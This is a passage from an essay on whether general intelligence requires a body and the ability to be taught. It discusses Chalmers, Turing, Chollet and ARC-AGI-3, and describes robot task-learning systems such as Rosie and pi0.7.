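The philosopher David Chalmers gives the fullest reply to arguments of this kind in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He reduces them to two premises, that language models have no senses and that genuine thought requires senses, and mainly attacks the second. He includes the bodily senses among the senses, and says that his arguments work just as well if thought is also said to require movement.

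Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description looks contradictory. Chalmers holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless something specific rules it out, so he considers what might rule out a pure thinker.

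One theory holds that all concepts come partly from sensory experience. Others hold that all thinking depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, tools, body or movement. He finds it plausible that some thought depends on each of these, but much less plausible that all thought does. The concept of red may well need sight, for example, but the concept of two doesn't seem to.

A pure thinker couldn't fully understand the color red, walking or dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. It also couldn't think of an object in front of it as "that".

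Language would remove some of these limits. A thinker that received text could learn about Barack Obama the way most of us did, from what other people wrote. Its word "Obama" would be causally connected to the man through the people who had used the name. Chalmers thinks the same is true of "water". A machine can therefore get the connection Harnad asks for through other people's use of words.

This is a strong reply to Harnad, since people rely on second-hand connections all the time, for example when they talk about Aristotle, whom nobody alive has met. It is a weaker reply to Fellous and colleagues, who ask how to make an intelligent machine, because Chalmers shows at most that a thinker without senses could exist. He thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop the ability to think. He also doesn't argue that language models think, only that their lack of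 senses doesn't prove that they don't.

The better evidence against the need for a body is experimental. Chalmers cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which found that models that had learned about colours and directions only from text arranged them internally in nearly the same way as models that had also learned from images. Other researchers have found that what a text-only model has learned can be adapted for controlling movement with surprisingly little extra training. These results suggest that models can learn from text much of what one would expect them to need a body to learn.

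Being unable to tell what "this" and "that" refer to matters more in household tasks than it does in philosophy. A parent showing a robot how to load the dishwasher will point and say "that one goes there". A machine without a camera can't see what the parent is pointing at, so it can't follow the lesson, however well it reasons.

### Physical ability as part of intelligence

Even if a machine can become intelligent without a body, physical ability might be part of what we mean by general intelligence. The simplest reason is that so much human work is physical. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI*, a forum post, describes an AI that automates software jobs, runs a laboratory and writes magnificent poetry but is of little use in construction, mining, farming or logistics, and argues that it isn't AGI. That seems right if "general" means covering the range of things that people do.

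Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, requires much more of an embodied system than physical parts. It has to depend on its surroundings for its own existence, as an organism does, so that what happens there matters to it. A robot that drops a wine glass loses nothing by it, and Bruiger doesn't think any robot so far is embodied in his sense.

This may explain why animals care about things and machines don't. But Bruiger also defines intelligence as the ability to survive, and accepts that every living thing is therefore intelligent. By that definition, bacteria would be intelligent, while a robot that had learned a hundred chores would only be displaying its makers' intelligence. Few people who use the term AGI want to define intelligence that way.

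Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that general intelligence does not need a body. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they call the demand for one an anthropocentric bias, and say people seem to make that demand only of AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain in a vat. They add that something that answered every question accurately would strike us as profoundly intelligent even if it never moved.

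Will Conner, one of their critics on that site, replies that no serious expert demands a human body, and that many are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, people ask for a body because general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's environment and adapting to it. He adds that the examples of the alien and the brain in the vat may persuade us that something is intelligent, but not that it is generally intelligent.

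Conner is right about the molluscs, and hardly anyone on either side wants to tie intelligence to one kind of body. People who want the definition to include physical ability therefore have to decide which body's abilities count. An octopus, as Chen and colleagues point out, can control its eight arms independently, which a person can't do. An octopus would fail a test based on human housework, just as people would fail one based on an octopus's life. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids this problem by favouring no particular senses, environment or hardware, but it also includes no particular physical task.

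AGI, however, usually means matching humans, and using humans as the standard is a choice. Chen and colleagues compare AI with humans only on "cognitive" tasks, while the forum post also includes physical ones. I don't see how any discovery about intelligence could show that one of these standards is the correct one.

 

### How definitions lost physical tasks

Early AI researchers took it for granted that general intelligence included physical work. Mitchell (2024), writing in Science, recalls Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also "grease a car" and "have a fight". In her account, the definition of AGI narrowed to "cognitive tasks" only after robotics proved so difficult. In an interview on Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she calls the word "cognitive" a caveat, since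 ChatGPT can't reroof a house and its makers leave such work out of their definition.

Mitchell also doubts that the caveat makes sense. She writes that many people who study human and animal minds are sceptical that anyone can separate the cognitive part of intelligence from the rest and capture it in a machine without a body.

Her history is persuasive for the decades after Minsky, but the separation of physical from intellectual ability is older than the failures of robotics. Turing made the distinction in 1950. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, find it in the 1854 report that led to Britain's civil service exams. The report called for a "proper distinction between mechanical and intellectual labour". Exams of this kind rewarded the person who could write down what was wrong with a boiler and order the parts, rather than the person who mended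 it. So AI researchers who dropped physical tasks were partly retreating from the failures of robotics, but they were also returning to a very old idea of what intelligence is.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known scale of progress towards AGI in *Position*, the paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". They state explicitly that a definition of AGI should cover cognitive tasks but not physical ones. They observe that most existing definitions already do this, and that the physical abilities of AI systems seem to lag behind their other abilities. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. They do require that a system can learn new tasks and knows when to ask a person for help.

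Morris and colleagues leave open whether a machine needs a body to acquire some of its knowledge. If it does, they say, embodiment may be critical to some paths towards AGI. This is consistent with their standard for AGI, which doesn't mention a body, because a machine might still need one to reach it.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition tests vision and hearing but leaves out motor skill and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. People can lose physical ability without becoming less intelligent, as when a surgeon breaks a wrist. This is a better reason to exclude physical ability than the slow progress of robots, which is evidence about engineering rather than intelligence.

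Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, object to separating the mind from the body in this way. If movement is "just robotics", they argue, one could strip out vision and language on the same grounds, until only abstract reasoning was left. Even abstract planning has to account for physical facts. To plan a route through a building, a robot needs information about how much headroom it requires and how much weight the floor will bear.

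Both sides have a point, because a physical task has several parts. To load a dishwasher, a robot has to recognise a wine glass, foresee that it will tip over, decide what to put in first and move its fingers. Only the finger movement depends mainly on motors. A definition of general intelligence that leaves out the whole task also leaves out the foresight and planning.

### Physical action as evidence

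Tan and Jaiswal, who work at the Singapore research agency A*STAR, also argue that physical action is the key to demonstrating AGI convincingly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No test for AGI has general acceptance, so a machine will count as AGI only when enough leading researchers agree that it is.
2. Superhuman skill at a difficult intellectual task doesn't convince them. Chess and Go programs can do nothing else, and small changes to the rules can throw them off.
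3. Broad formal knowledge doesn't convince them either. Language models pass exams in many subjects, but they also make things up and do badly on common sense.
4. Good results on written tests of common sense would win over some researchers, but writing can't test common sense fully, because it leaves out most of the situation.
5. The real world is unpredictable, doesn't wait and never repeats itself exactly. A machine that copes with it for a long time has to combine common sense with many other abilities.
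6. The most convincing demonstration would therefore be a robot that learns and performs a broad range of everyday tasks in the real world over an extended period.

They use food to illustrate the limits of writing, because nobody could write out all the exceptions to a statement about what can be eaten. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" is true only if somebody has cooked it and the eater's religion and allergies allow it. Whether you can eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax.

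Several of their statements about language models are now out of date. They wrote in 2023 that few people were claiming AGI had arrived, but Huang, Brockman, and Chen and colleagues have all claimed it since. Their statement that models do badly on common sense no longer holds in general. A language model had already matched people on the Winograd schemas in 2019, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the goals of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Models still make things up, although Chen and colleagues say they do so less than before.

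These changes weaken the premise about formal knowledge but leave most of the argument intact. Tan and Jaiswal expected people to remain unconvinced even if models stopped making things up, and many of the critics on Daily Nous are unconvinced. But Chen and colleagues were convinced without seeing a robot do anything.

The conclusion is the weakest step in Tan and Jaiswal's argument. They argue that since three kinds of evidence have failed to convince researchers, it "stands to reason" that the fourth is more definitive. But the failure of three kinds doesn't show that the fourth will succeed. Researchers might watch a robot run a household for a year and still find a reason not to count it, as they did with chess. Tan and Jaiswal offer no survey of what researchers would accept.

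A better argument for their conclusion, and the one behind the coffee test, is that nobody can prepare a robot for every kitchen. If a robot managed in many unfamiliar homes, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, since the cause might be a mechanical problem with the robot's fingers.

### Four hard cases

Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who was severely paralysed and, as Johnson relates, interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, so a definition can't require each individual to move well. His physics also convinced people without any physical demonstration. But he is a poor example of learning without a body, because he grew up walking and handling things, and he could still see and hear after he lost the ability to move.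 For this reason, Conner objects to mentioning him alongside a brain in a vat.

Someone who can't move could still make coffee in an unfamiliar house by telling a helper where to look and what to do. A household test could give a machine a capable helper too, which would test its knowledge of the task separately from its physical ability.

A language model trained on text and images has something like sight, but it can't act on what it sees, so it isn't embodied in the usual sense. If machines needed senses to become intelligent, one would expect images to help a great deal. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got equal or very similar scores on standardised tests such as law exams. This is some evidence that images aren't essential. But law exams consist of words, and a test of whether a glass will fit on a shelf might give a different result.

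**An agent in a simulated world.** Fellous and colleagues count simulated bodies as embodiment. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) does too, including virtual avatars as well as robots and smart glasses. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also allows a virtual environment, but the demonstration they ask for must take place in the real world. Harnad wanted contact with the real world, and DREAMT describes him as unconvinced by simulated robots.

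If a simulated body is good enough for learning, then learning probably depends on feedback, as Conner suggested, and not on a physical body. That makes the requirement for a body much easier to meet, because a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again also gets feedback from its actions. Fung and colleagues don't consider agents embodied if they exist only on the web and have no visual form, but it isn't obvious why a visible form should matter to learning.

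A simulation is less useful as evidence than a physical test because its designers decide what can go wrong, and they may not have thought of a wet glass or a cat on the worktop.

A **remotely operated robot** with cameras and arms might load the dishwasher perfectly, but a person makes its decisions. Fung and colleagues say that robots under remote control lack the autonomy of true AI agents. Physical skill therefore isn't enough to make a machine intelligent. The robot's success is evidence of the operator's intelligence and of good hardware. If a language model took over the controls, the same success would be evidence about the model, which would have a body for as long as it stayed connected.

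## Defining general intelligence by what a system can be taught

Some researchers treat the ability to learn from instruction as the core of general intelligence. In their view, a machine that people can teach is general even if it could do little at first. A remotely operated robot wouldn't qualify, because if a family taught it to lay the table, only the operator would learn how.

### Turing's child machine

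Turing came to this idea by estimating how long it would take to write a thinking program by hand. He guessed that a program good enough for the imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work, and he wanted a faster method.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could simulate a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, which would make it easy to program. He did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected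 it to be faster, since an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a way to fix it.

Turing also saw that rewards and punishments are a slow way to teach. He argued that a pupil who gets nothing else can't receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. If a family has eight knives, and any combination of them might be the good ones, there are 2⁸, or 256, possibilities. A robot that learns only from rewards and punishments may need eight of them to find out which knives to keep out of the dishwasher, while a person could tell it in one sentence that the good knives have black handles. Turing concluded that the machine also needed a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

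Turing thought a machine could be educated without a complete body. His machine would have no legs, so nobody could send it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow.

At the end of the paper he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess or by giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as parents teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought researchers should try both. Language models eventually learned English differently, from enormous amounts of text.

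### Educable systems and the employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, applied the same idea to paid work. In a 2005 article that Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. These systems would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn. In the slides for his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson named Turing's child programme as an example of this approach.

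Nilsson's employment test doesn't itself require an educable system, because a thousand separate programs could do a thousand jobs. According to MIRI's survey, Nilsson asked only that machines have the potential to automate jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Programs built for those jobs would become obsolete with them, whereas people could retrain an educable system.

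The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the closest thing to an employment test now in use. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that somebody paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

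The index leaves out every job that a person can't do remotely. Nilsson's slides show 22 sample jobs from a list of more than 1,500. An agent with a computer could attempt some of them, such as proofreader, paralegal and financial examiner. At least eight are mainly manual, including dishwasher, housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, home health aide and small engine repairer. A perfect score on the index wouldn't be evidence that a machine could do any of those eight. The index also scores finished projects, so it doesn't measure whether a client could teach the agent to do the next project better.

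### Sending a machine to school

Goertzel's robot student must take university classes "in the same way as humans" to earn its degree. Without that condition, a language model that already knew the material could earn the degree without learning anything. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, shares Mitchell's worry about giving machines exams meant for people. The test would work better if the courses covered material too recent to be in the machine's training data.

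Adams and his eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, would start teaching the machine much earlier. Their proposals came out of a 2009 workshop, and their first requirement is that nobody should have to reprogram the system for a new task. They contrast such a system with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's technology would have needed so much reprogramming for call-centre work that they compare it to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

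In the preschool scenario, a robot or a simulated agent spends its time in a room with a table of blocks, balls to throw, a corner for acting and a circle of chairs for talking with people. It doesn't have to behave exactly like a child, but testers can give it versions of the tasks that psychologists use with young children. In the reading scenario, the system works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the pupils. It starts with picture books, where much of the story is in the pictures.

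In the school scenario, a simulated student appears on a big screen in a real high-school classroom. The student has to make academic progress at a human pace and get along with its classmates. Hidden staff may see and hear for it, so that researchers can study learning before they have solved perception. That is sensible for research, but success with this help would not show whether the machine could follow a lesson by itself.

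One of their sample tasks directly measures how well a system can be taught. The system must learn to build a structure, such as a pyramid of blocks, from imitation and rewards, and then learn faster when the teacher also explains in words. Most of the scenarios have no pass marks, though, and Adams and colleagues admit that their list gives no precise measure of progress.

### Choosing the task after building the machine

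A system like Muehlhauser's Kludge AI could pass any published list of tasks if its makers wrote a separate program for each task. Adams and colleagues call this a "big switch statement" and reply that many of their tasks involve learning, so even the separate programs would have to learn a great deal.

If a machine can be taught, the tester can choose the task after the developers have finished, which is a stronger safeguard. Adams and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary preschool or textbook instead of one named in advance. They also propose a contest in which a system must learn video games that its developers have never seen.

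AI systems had already mastered some fifty Atari games, but their developers knew the games and could build their own understanding of them into the systems. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, says in *Measuring AGI* (2025) that such a system borrows its intelligence from the developer. He wanted to know whether a machine could beat a hundred games that neither it nor its developers had seen.

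*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its interactive test, reports how much a model can gain from help designed by people. Researchers studied three public games and built software to help a model play games of that kind. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The software evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others, and the model couldn't come up with its own.

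### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls the efficient learning that he equates with intelligence "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". His measure takes three things into account:

- **Priors** are what the system has before it meets the tasks, such as knowledge that its makers built in.
- **Experience** is the practice it gets, for example a number of demonstrations or hours of play.
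- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those in the practice.

Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. During training, the system sees examples of the task, gets feedback and keeps revising its skill program. The finished program must then handle new examples during evaluation. A robot's routine for loading the dishwasher would be a skill program, and Chollet wants to measure how efficiently the robot learned it.

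As a simplified example, suppose two robots can't fold towels. Robot A learns to fold eight out of ten correctly after 10 demonstrations, and Robot B reaches the same level after 40. They are now equally skilled, but A learned four times as efficiently, because it gained 8 percentage points per demonstration and B gained 2.

The comparison is fair only if the other conditions match. If A's makers had trained it on 5,000 recordings of people folding shirts, those recordings might explain its head start. If the testers gave A the same towels it had practised on and gave B fitted sheets, B's task was much harder. Chollet's own version covers a range of tasks and uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs.

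He insists on counting priors because developers who can build in as many as they like can keep raising a system's skill without making it any better at learning. But he still wants machines to have some priors. On his reading of developmental psychology, people are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects and agents with goals, and with some grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. These assumptions make us quick learners, so a machine meant to be taught should probably start with more built-in knowledge than Turing's comparison to a notebook suggests.

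The definition is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders don't know what data they learned from. Kamradt would ideally compare systems by the energy and training data they use. Since companies keep those figures private, he uses the cost of a run and the number of actions the system takes instead. These proxies measure how much experience a model needs during the test but leave out its earlier training, so a model that was trained inefficiently could still look very efficient.

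One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, raises a broader doubt about whether the whole intuitive notion of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet could accept that. He offers his definition as a useful one, not the "one true" one, and ties it to tasks that matter to people because he thinks human intelligence is specialised.

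### Learning without a teacher

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea to learning without a teacher, using games that come with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games leave out words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that players can't rely on knowing them.

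The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the machine's, squared. If the human number is 10, a machine that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a machine gets only a little extra credit for beating the human number.

The human figure is roughly the median among those who completed the level. ARC Prize asked ten members of the public to try each game and considered it for the test if at least two solved it completely. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, it means that some people can solve each one, and a typical person might well get stuck on several.

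At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that year, nearly four times the previous record. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's competition. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The highest scores for the GPT and Gemini models come from setups that also preserve the model's reasoning between moves.

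| Model | Standard setup | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In 2025, Kamradt said he expected the test to last years, not decades. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it about six months after the launch, by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track what was happening. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The best models now meet the efficiency half of that definition on these games, but "any skill" covers much more than grid puzzles. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, which will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

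ARC-AGI-3 tests only the ability to work out an unexplained game, which is different from the ability to learn from a teacher. A household robot needs both. By exploring the family's kitchen, it might discover how the dishwasher door opens and that wine glasses tip over, but it could explore for a year without discovering which knives the family considers the good ones, because that depends on the family. Conversely, a machine might follow instructions perfectly but be helpless without them.

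### Cumulative learning

A system learns cumulatively if the tasks it has already learned reduce the teaching it needs for a later one. To measure this, a tester needs two identical copies of the system. One copy learns tasks A and B, and then both copies learn task C to the same standard from the same teacher. Write N(C) for the amount of teaching the fresh copy needs, and N(C | A, B) for the amount the experienced copy needs. The system has learned cumulatively if N(C | A, B) is smaller than N(C), and the saving is

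1 − N(C | A, B) / N(C).

The unit can be instructions, demonstrations or minutes, as long as it is the same for both copies. The experienced copy should also still be able to do A and B, since a machine that forgets how to use the dishwasher while it learns to lay the table isn't accumulating skills. Nobody could run this experiment properly on a child, because there is no identical child who missed the earlier lessons.

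Suppose the family has taught one robot to load the dishwasher and lay the table. They now teach it to unload the dishwasher and put everything away, and they teach the same job to a copy that has had no lessons. The instructions and counts in this example are invented.

| Instruction for unloading | Fresh robot | Robot with two earlier lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens downwards and the racks slide out | Needed | Known from loading |
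| Hold wine glasses lightly | Needed | Known from loading |
| Plates go in the cupboard by the window | Needed | Known from laying the table |
| Glasses go on the shelf above the plates | Needed | Known from laying the table |
| Cutlery goes in the top drawer | Needed | Known from laying the table |
| Empty the bottom rack first, so the top one doesn't drip on it | Needed | Needed |
| Dry anything that is still wet | Needed | Needed |
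| **Total** | **7** | **2** |

The saving is 1 − 2/7, or about 71%. To achieve it, the robot has to infer that clean plates go back in the cupboard it took them from when it laid the table. A robot that had memorised the earlier tasks as fixed sequences of movements might need all seven instructions again.

The more a machine already knows, the more this test has to rely on facts it couldn't have known, such as where a particular family keeps its plates. A robot with a good language model would probably know that wet dishes need drying and wine glasses need care. In the example, the fresh copy might then need only the three instructions about where things go, and the experienced copy might need none. If the task had involved no facts specific to the household, neither copy would have needed teaching, and the experiment would have shown no saving.

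ARC-AGI-3 tests cumulative learning within a game, because later levels build on earlier ones, but it nearly rules out cumulative learning between games. Its designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. That rule is good for preventing systems from preparing in advance, but it might well reject loading and unloading a dishwasher as a pair, and a cumulative learner relies on the overlap between such tasks.

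### Three difficult cases

A robot that could do a thousand chores perfectly but never learn another might count as generally intelligent under a definition based on performance. A definition based on teachability would exclude it, which seems right, because a family that bought an appliance the robot's makers hadn't planned for couldn't teach the robot to use it. If the robot could do everything a person can do, excluding it would be harder to defend and would seem pedantic, at least until somebody invented a new task that it couldn't learn.

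A newly built child machine is the opposite case, because it has almost no skills but learns whatever anyone teaches it. Chollet's definition can rate it as highly intelligent, because he treats skill as the output of intelligence and not as intelligence itself. That fits how people think about bright children, whom they call intelligent even though the children couldn't do a paralegal's job. But the tester can't tell on the first day how far the machine will get. It might learn quickly up to the level of a three-year-old and then stop. A definition based on teachability therefore has to specify how advanced the tasks must eventually become, and testing a machine against it may take a long time.

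A language model that learns within one conversation and then forgets is a more practical problem. Suppose someone tells it which knives are the good ones, and it applies this correctly all evening. The next day's conversation starts with no record of the last, so the person has to explain again. The model was teachable for an evening, but its learning doesn't accumulate from day to day.

Forgetting can lower a model's score a lot even within a single game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off.

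The memory can be stored outside the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that writes files as it plays, recording the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and code it can reuse. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, although its underlying network isn't trained on the test games. If a household robot kept such files from one day to the next, and they shortened later lessons, it would meet the definition of cumulative learning, because the definition concerns how much teaching the whole system needs.

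Notes may work less well for physical skill. A file can record that wine glasses need a light grip, but the robot may still have to practise to find out how light.

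## How a robot learns a new task from a person

A robot has to learn what laying the table means before it can get better at it. In most machine learning research, people define the task in advance. A chess programmer, for example, supplies the board, the legal moves and the definition of checkmate, and the program only has to learn to play well. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) gave its name to a process in which a machine learns the definition of a task through natural interaction with a human instructor, and can then learn to do the task well.

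Their article came out of a 2014 workshop and lists what a complete system would need:

- It should learn many kinds of task. Some tasks have an end state, such as a full dishwasher, while others, such as patrolling a building, consist of carrying on in a certain way.
- It should connect each instruction with what it sees and already knows, and turn the result into action. That includes recognising when it has succeeded or failed.
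- It should learn from very little. A teacher has limited patience, so the robot has to get something out of every instruction and avoid questions with obvious answers. Its learning shouldn't slow down as its knowledge grows.
- Untrained people should be able to teach it with ordinary language, gestures, sketches and simple demonstrations, and it should cope with their mistakes.
- It should be able to use each lesson immediately, because the teaching happens while the robot is doing the task. Even a few seconds of processing could disrupt the conversation.

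Laird and his co-authors also warn that a machine's surroundings can let it perform a task without learning all of it. If a computer lists the legal moves at every turn, a program can play legal chess by choosing at random, and it will never learn the rules well enough to explain them. With a real board and pieces, it has to know when it may castle. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a kitchen when plates fit into a dishwasher rack in only one way, because a robot can then load them correctly without having learned how they should go.

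### A lesson for Rosie

Laird's group at the University of Michigan built a system called Rosie to learn this way. People teach Rosie by typing simple English. It has controlled a tabletop arm and two mobile robots, as well as simulated versions of them. Rosie runs on Soar, a software architecture that combines rules with several kinds of memory.

Mininger and Laird (2018), in *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, describe how Rosie learns the word "discard":

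1. The instructor types "Discard the soda." Rosie knows no task with that name, so it creates a new entry in its memory, with an empty slot for whatever object someone wants to discard.
2. Rosie asks what the goal is, and the instructor replies that the soda should be in the garbage. The soda was part of the command, so Rosie assumes that other objects could take its place. The garbage appears only in the goal, so Rosie treats it as part of what "discard" means.
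3. Rosie looks for a series of actions that would achieve the goal. When it can't find the first one, it asks what to do next. The instructor tells it to pick up the soda. Rosie does so and works out the rest by itself, which is to go to the garbage and put the soda in.
4. Afterwards, Rosie goes back over the episode in its memory and works out why each action helped. It stores the results as general rules. One of them is that if it is discarding something, is holding it and is next to the garbage, it should put it in.

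The next time someone asks Rosie to discard something, it needs no teaching, even if the object is different. If it can't see the garbage, it can work out from the goal that it has to find the garbage first. Rosie also learns when discarding is possible and what it achieves, so it can use discarding as a step in a larger task. For example, someone later teaching it to clear a table could say "discard the can" without explaining how.

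This lesson took three short instructions. Teaching Rosie to lead a tour of two rooms took six instructions, and the instructor never gave a goal, because a tour doesn't change the building. Rosie stored the tour as a procedure with four steps in a fixed order. To learn to deliver a package, Rosie would normally have needed only the command and the goal, but the researchers had removed its knowledge of what picking something up achieves, so it needed one extra instruction.

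*Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, by Laird, Mohan and colleagues, reports that Rosie can learn more than forty simple games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and the Tower of Hanoi, as well as tasks such as cooking, storing and fetching. Any word Rosie doesn't know can start a lesson. If somebody asks for the red block and Rosie doesn't know "red", it asks to see some red objects and can then use the word in every later task.

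Rosie's programmers had built in quite a lot. It could already pick things up, put them down and drive along a hallway. They had also given it the concepts of colour, size and shape, and some basic spatial relations. The researchers kept its surroundings simple and its sensors accurate enough that it didn't have to reason about errors in seeing or moving.

The 2018 version of Rosie had limits that would matter in a family's kitchen. It couldn't handle instructions about groups, such as "all the red blocks", or learn that "store" means putting milk in the fridge but cereal in the pantry. Most importantly, it couldn't learn new movements. Rosie learned what tasks were, as Laird and his co-authors wanted, but it could only build them from movements that a programmer had already supplied. To teach it to hold a wine glass lightly, a person would have needed a programmer to add a light grip first.

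### Vision-language-action models

The method that now dominates, the vision-language-action model, has the opposite strengths. It is a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns these movements from examples, so nobody has to program a grip.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They started with a network that could already relate images to text and trained it on a large collection of recordings, many of which show robots doing tasks while a person steers them by remote control. Each robot recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the movements that came next. Training adjusts the network until it can predict the movements from the images, the joint positions and a description of the task.

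While the robot works, the network predicts 50 small movements at a time. The robot makes the first 15 or 25, then the network predicts again from new images. On most of the company's robots, 50 movements take one second. The text that directs the network can specify the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), speed and quality. Speed and quality labels let the researchers train on clumsy recordings as well as good ones. They label the clumsy ones as low quality, and always ask for the highest quality when they use the robot.

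This kind of learning takes a lot of data. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) notes that RT-1, an earlier model, needed about 130,000 demonstrations for 744 tasks, or roughly 175 each. Research on difficult two-armed tasks suggests they need about 8,000 demonstrations each. Few families would demonstrate a chore 175 times, so a robot that could learn only this way wouldn't be the educable system that Nilsson wanted.

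### Following an instruction and learning a task

A robot that picks up a spoon when someone tells it to may be using a skill it already had rather than learning a new one.

Earlier models often ignored instructions and did whatever they had usually done in that scene. Ai and colleagues tested for this by reversing a familiar task. In their recordings, dishes always went into one bin and rubbish into another, so they told the robot to swap them. π0.7 did this much better than its predecessors, which shows that it responds to the words of an instruction, but not that anyone can teach it.

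The coaching experiment comes closer to teaching. None of the robot recordings showed anyone loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the task was too complex for π0.7 to do from a single command. But a person could talk it through the steps with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". At this stage the robot was still only following instructions, and the coaching had not made it any better at doing the task alone.

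The researchers then used the coach's instructions to train a second network to choose the next instruction based on the scene. The robot did five new tasks about as well with this network as it had with live coaching, and nobody had to record new movements.

The robot had now acquired new tasks, since it could do things alone that it couldn't before. Like Rosie with its tour, it had learned a sequence but no new movements. Rosie could use its lesson immediately, but engineers had to train a network before π0.7 could use its own. The air fryer wasn't completely new to π0.7, because similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company.

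Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, criticize most robot control methods for giving users few ways to redirect, correct or teach the robot. Their system has a teaching mode for difficult or long tasks, and they use the teaching sessions to improve the model. The system averaged a 73.8% success rate across nine real tasks, one of which it had learned through teaching.

### Teaching by demonstration and video

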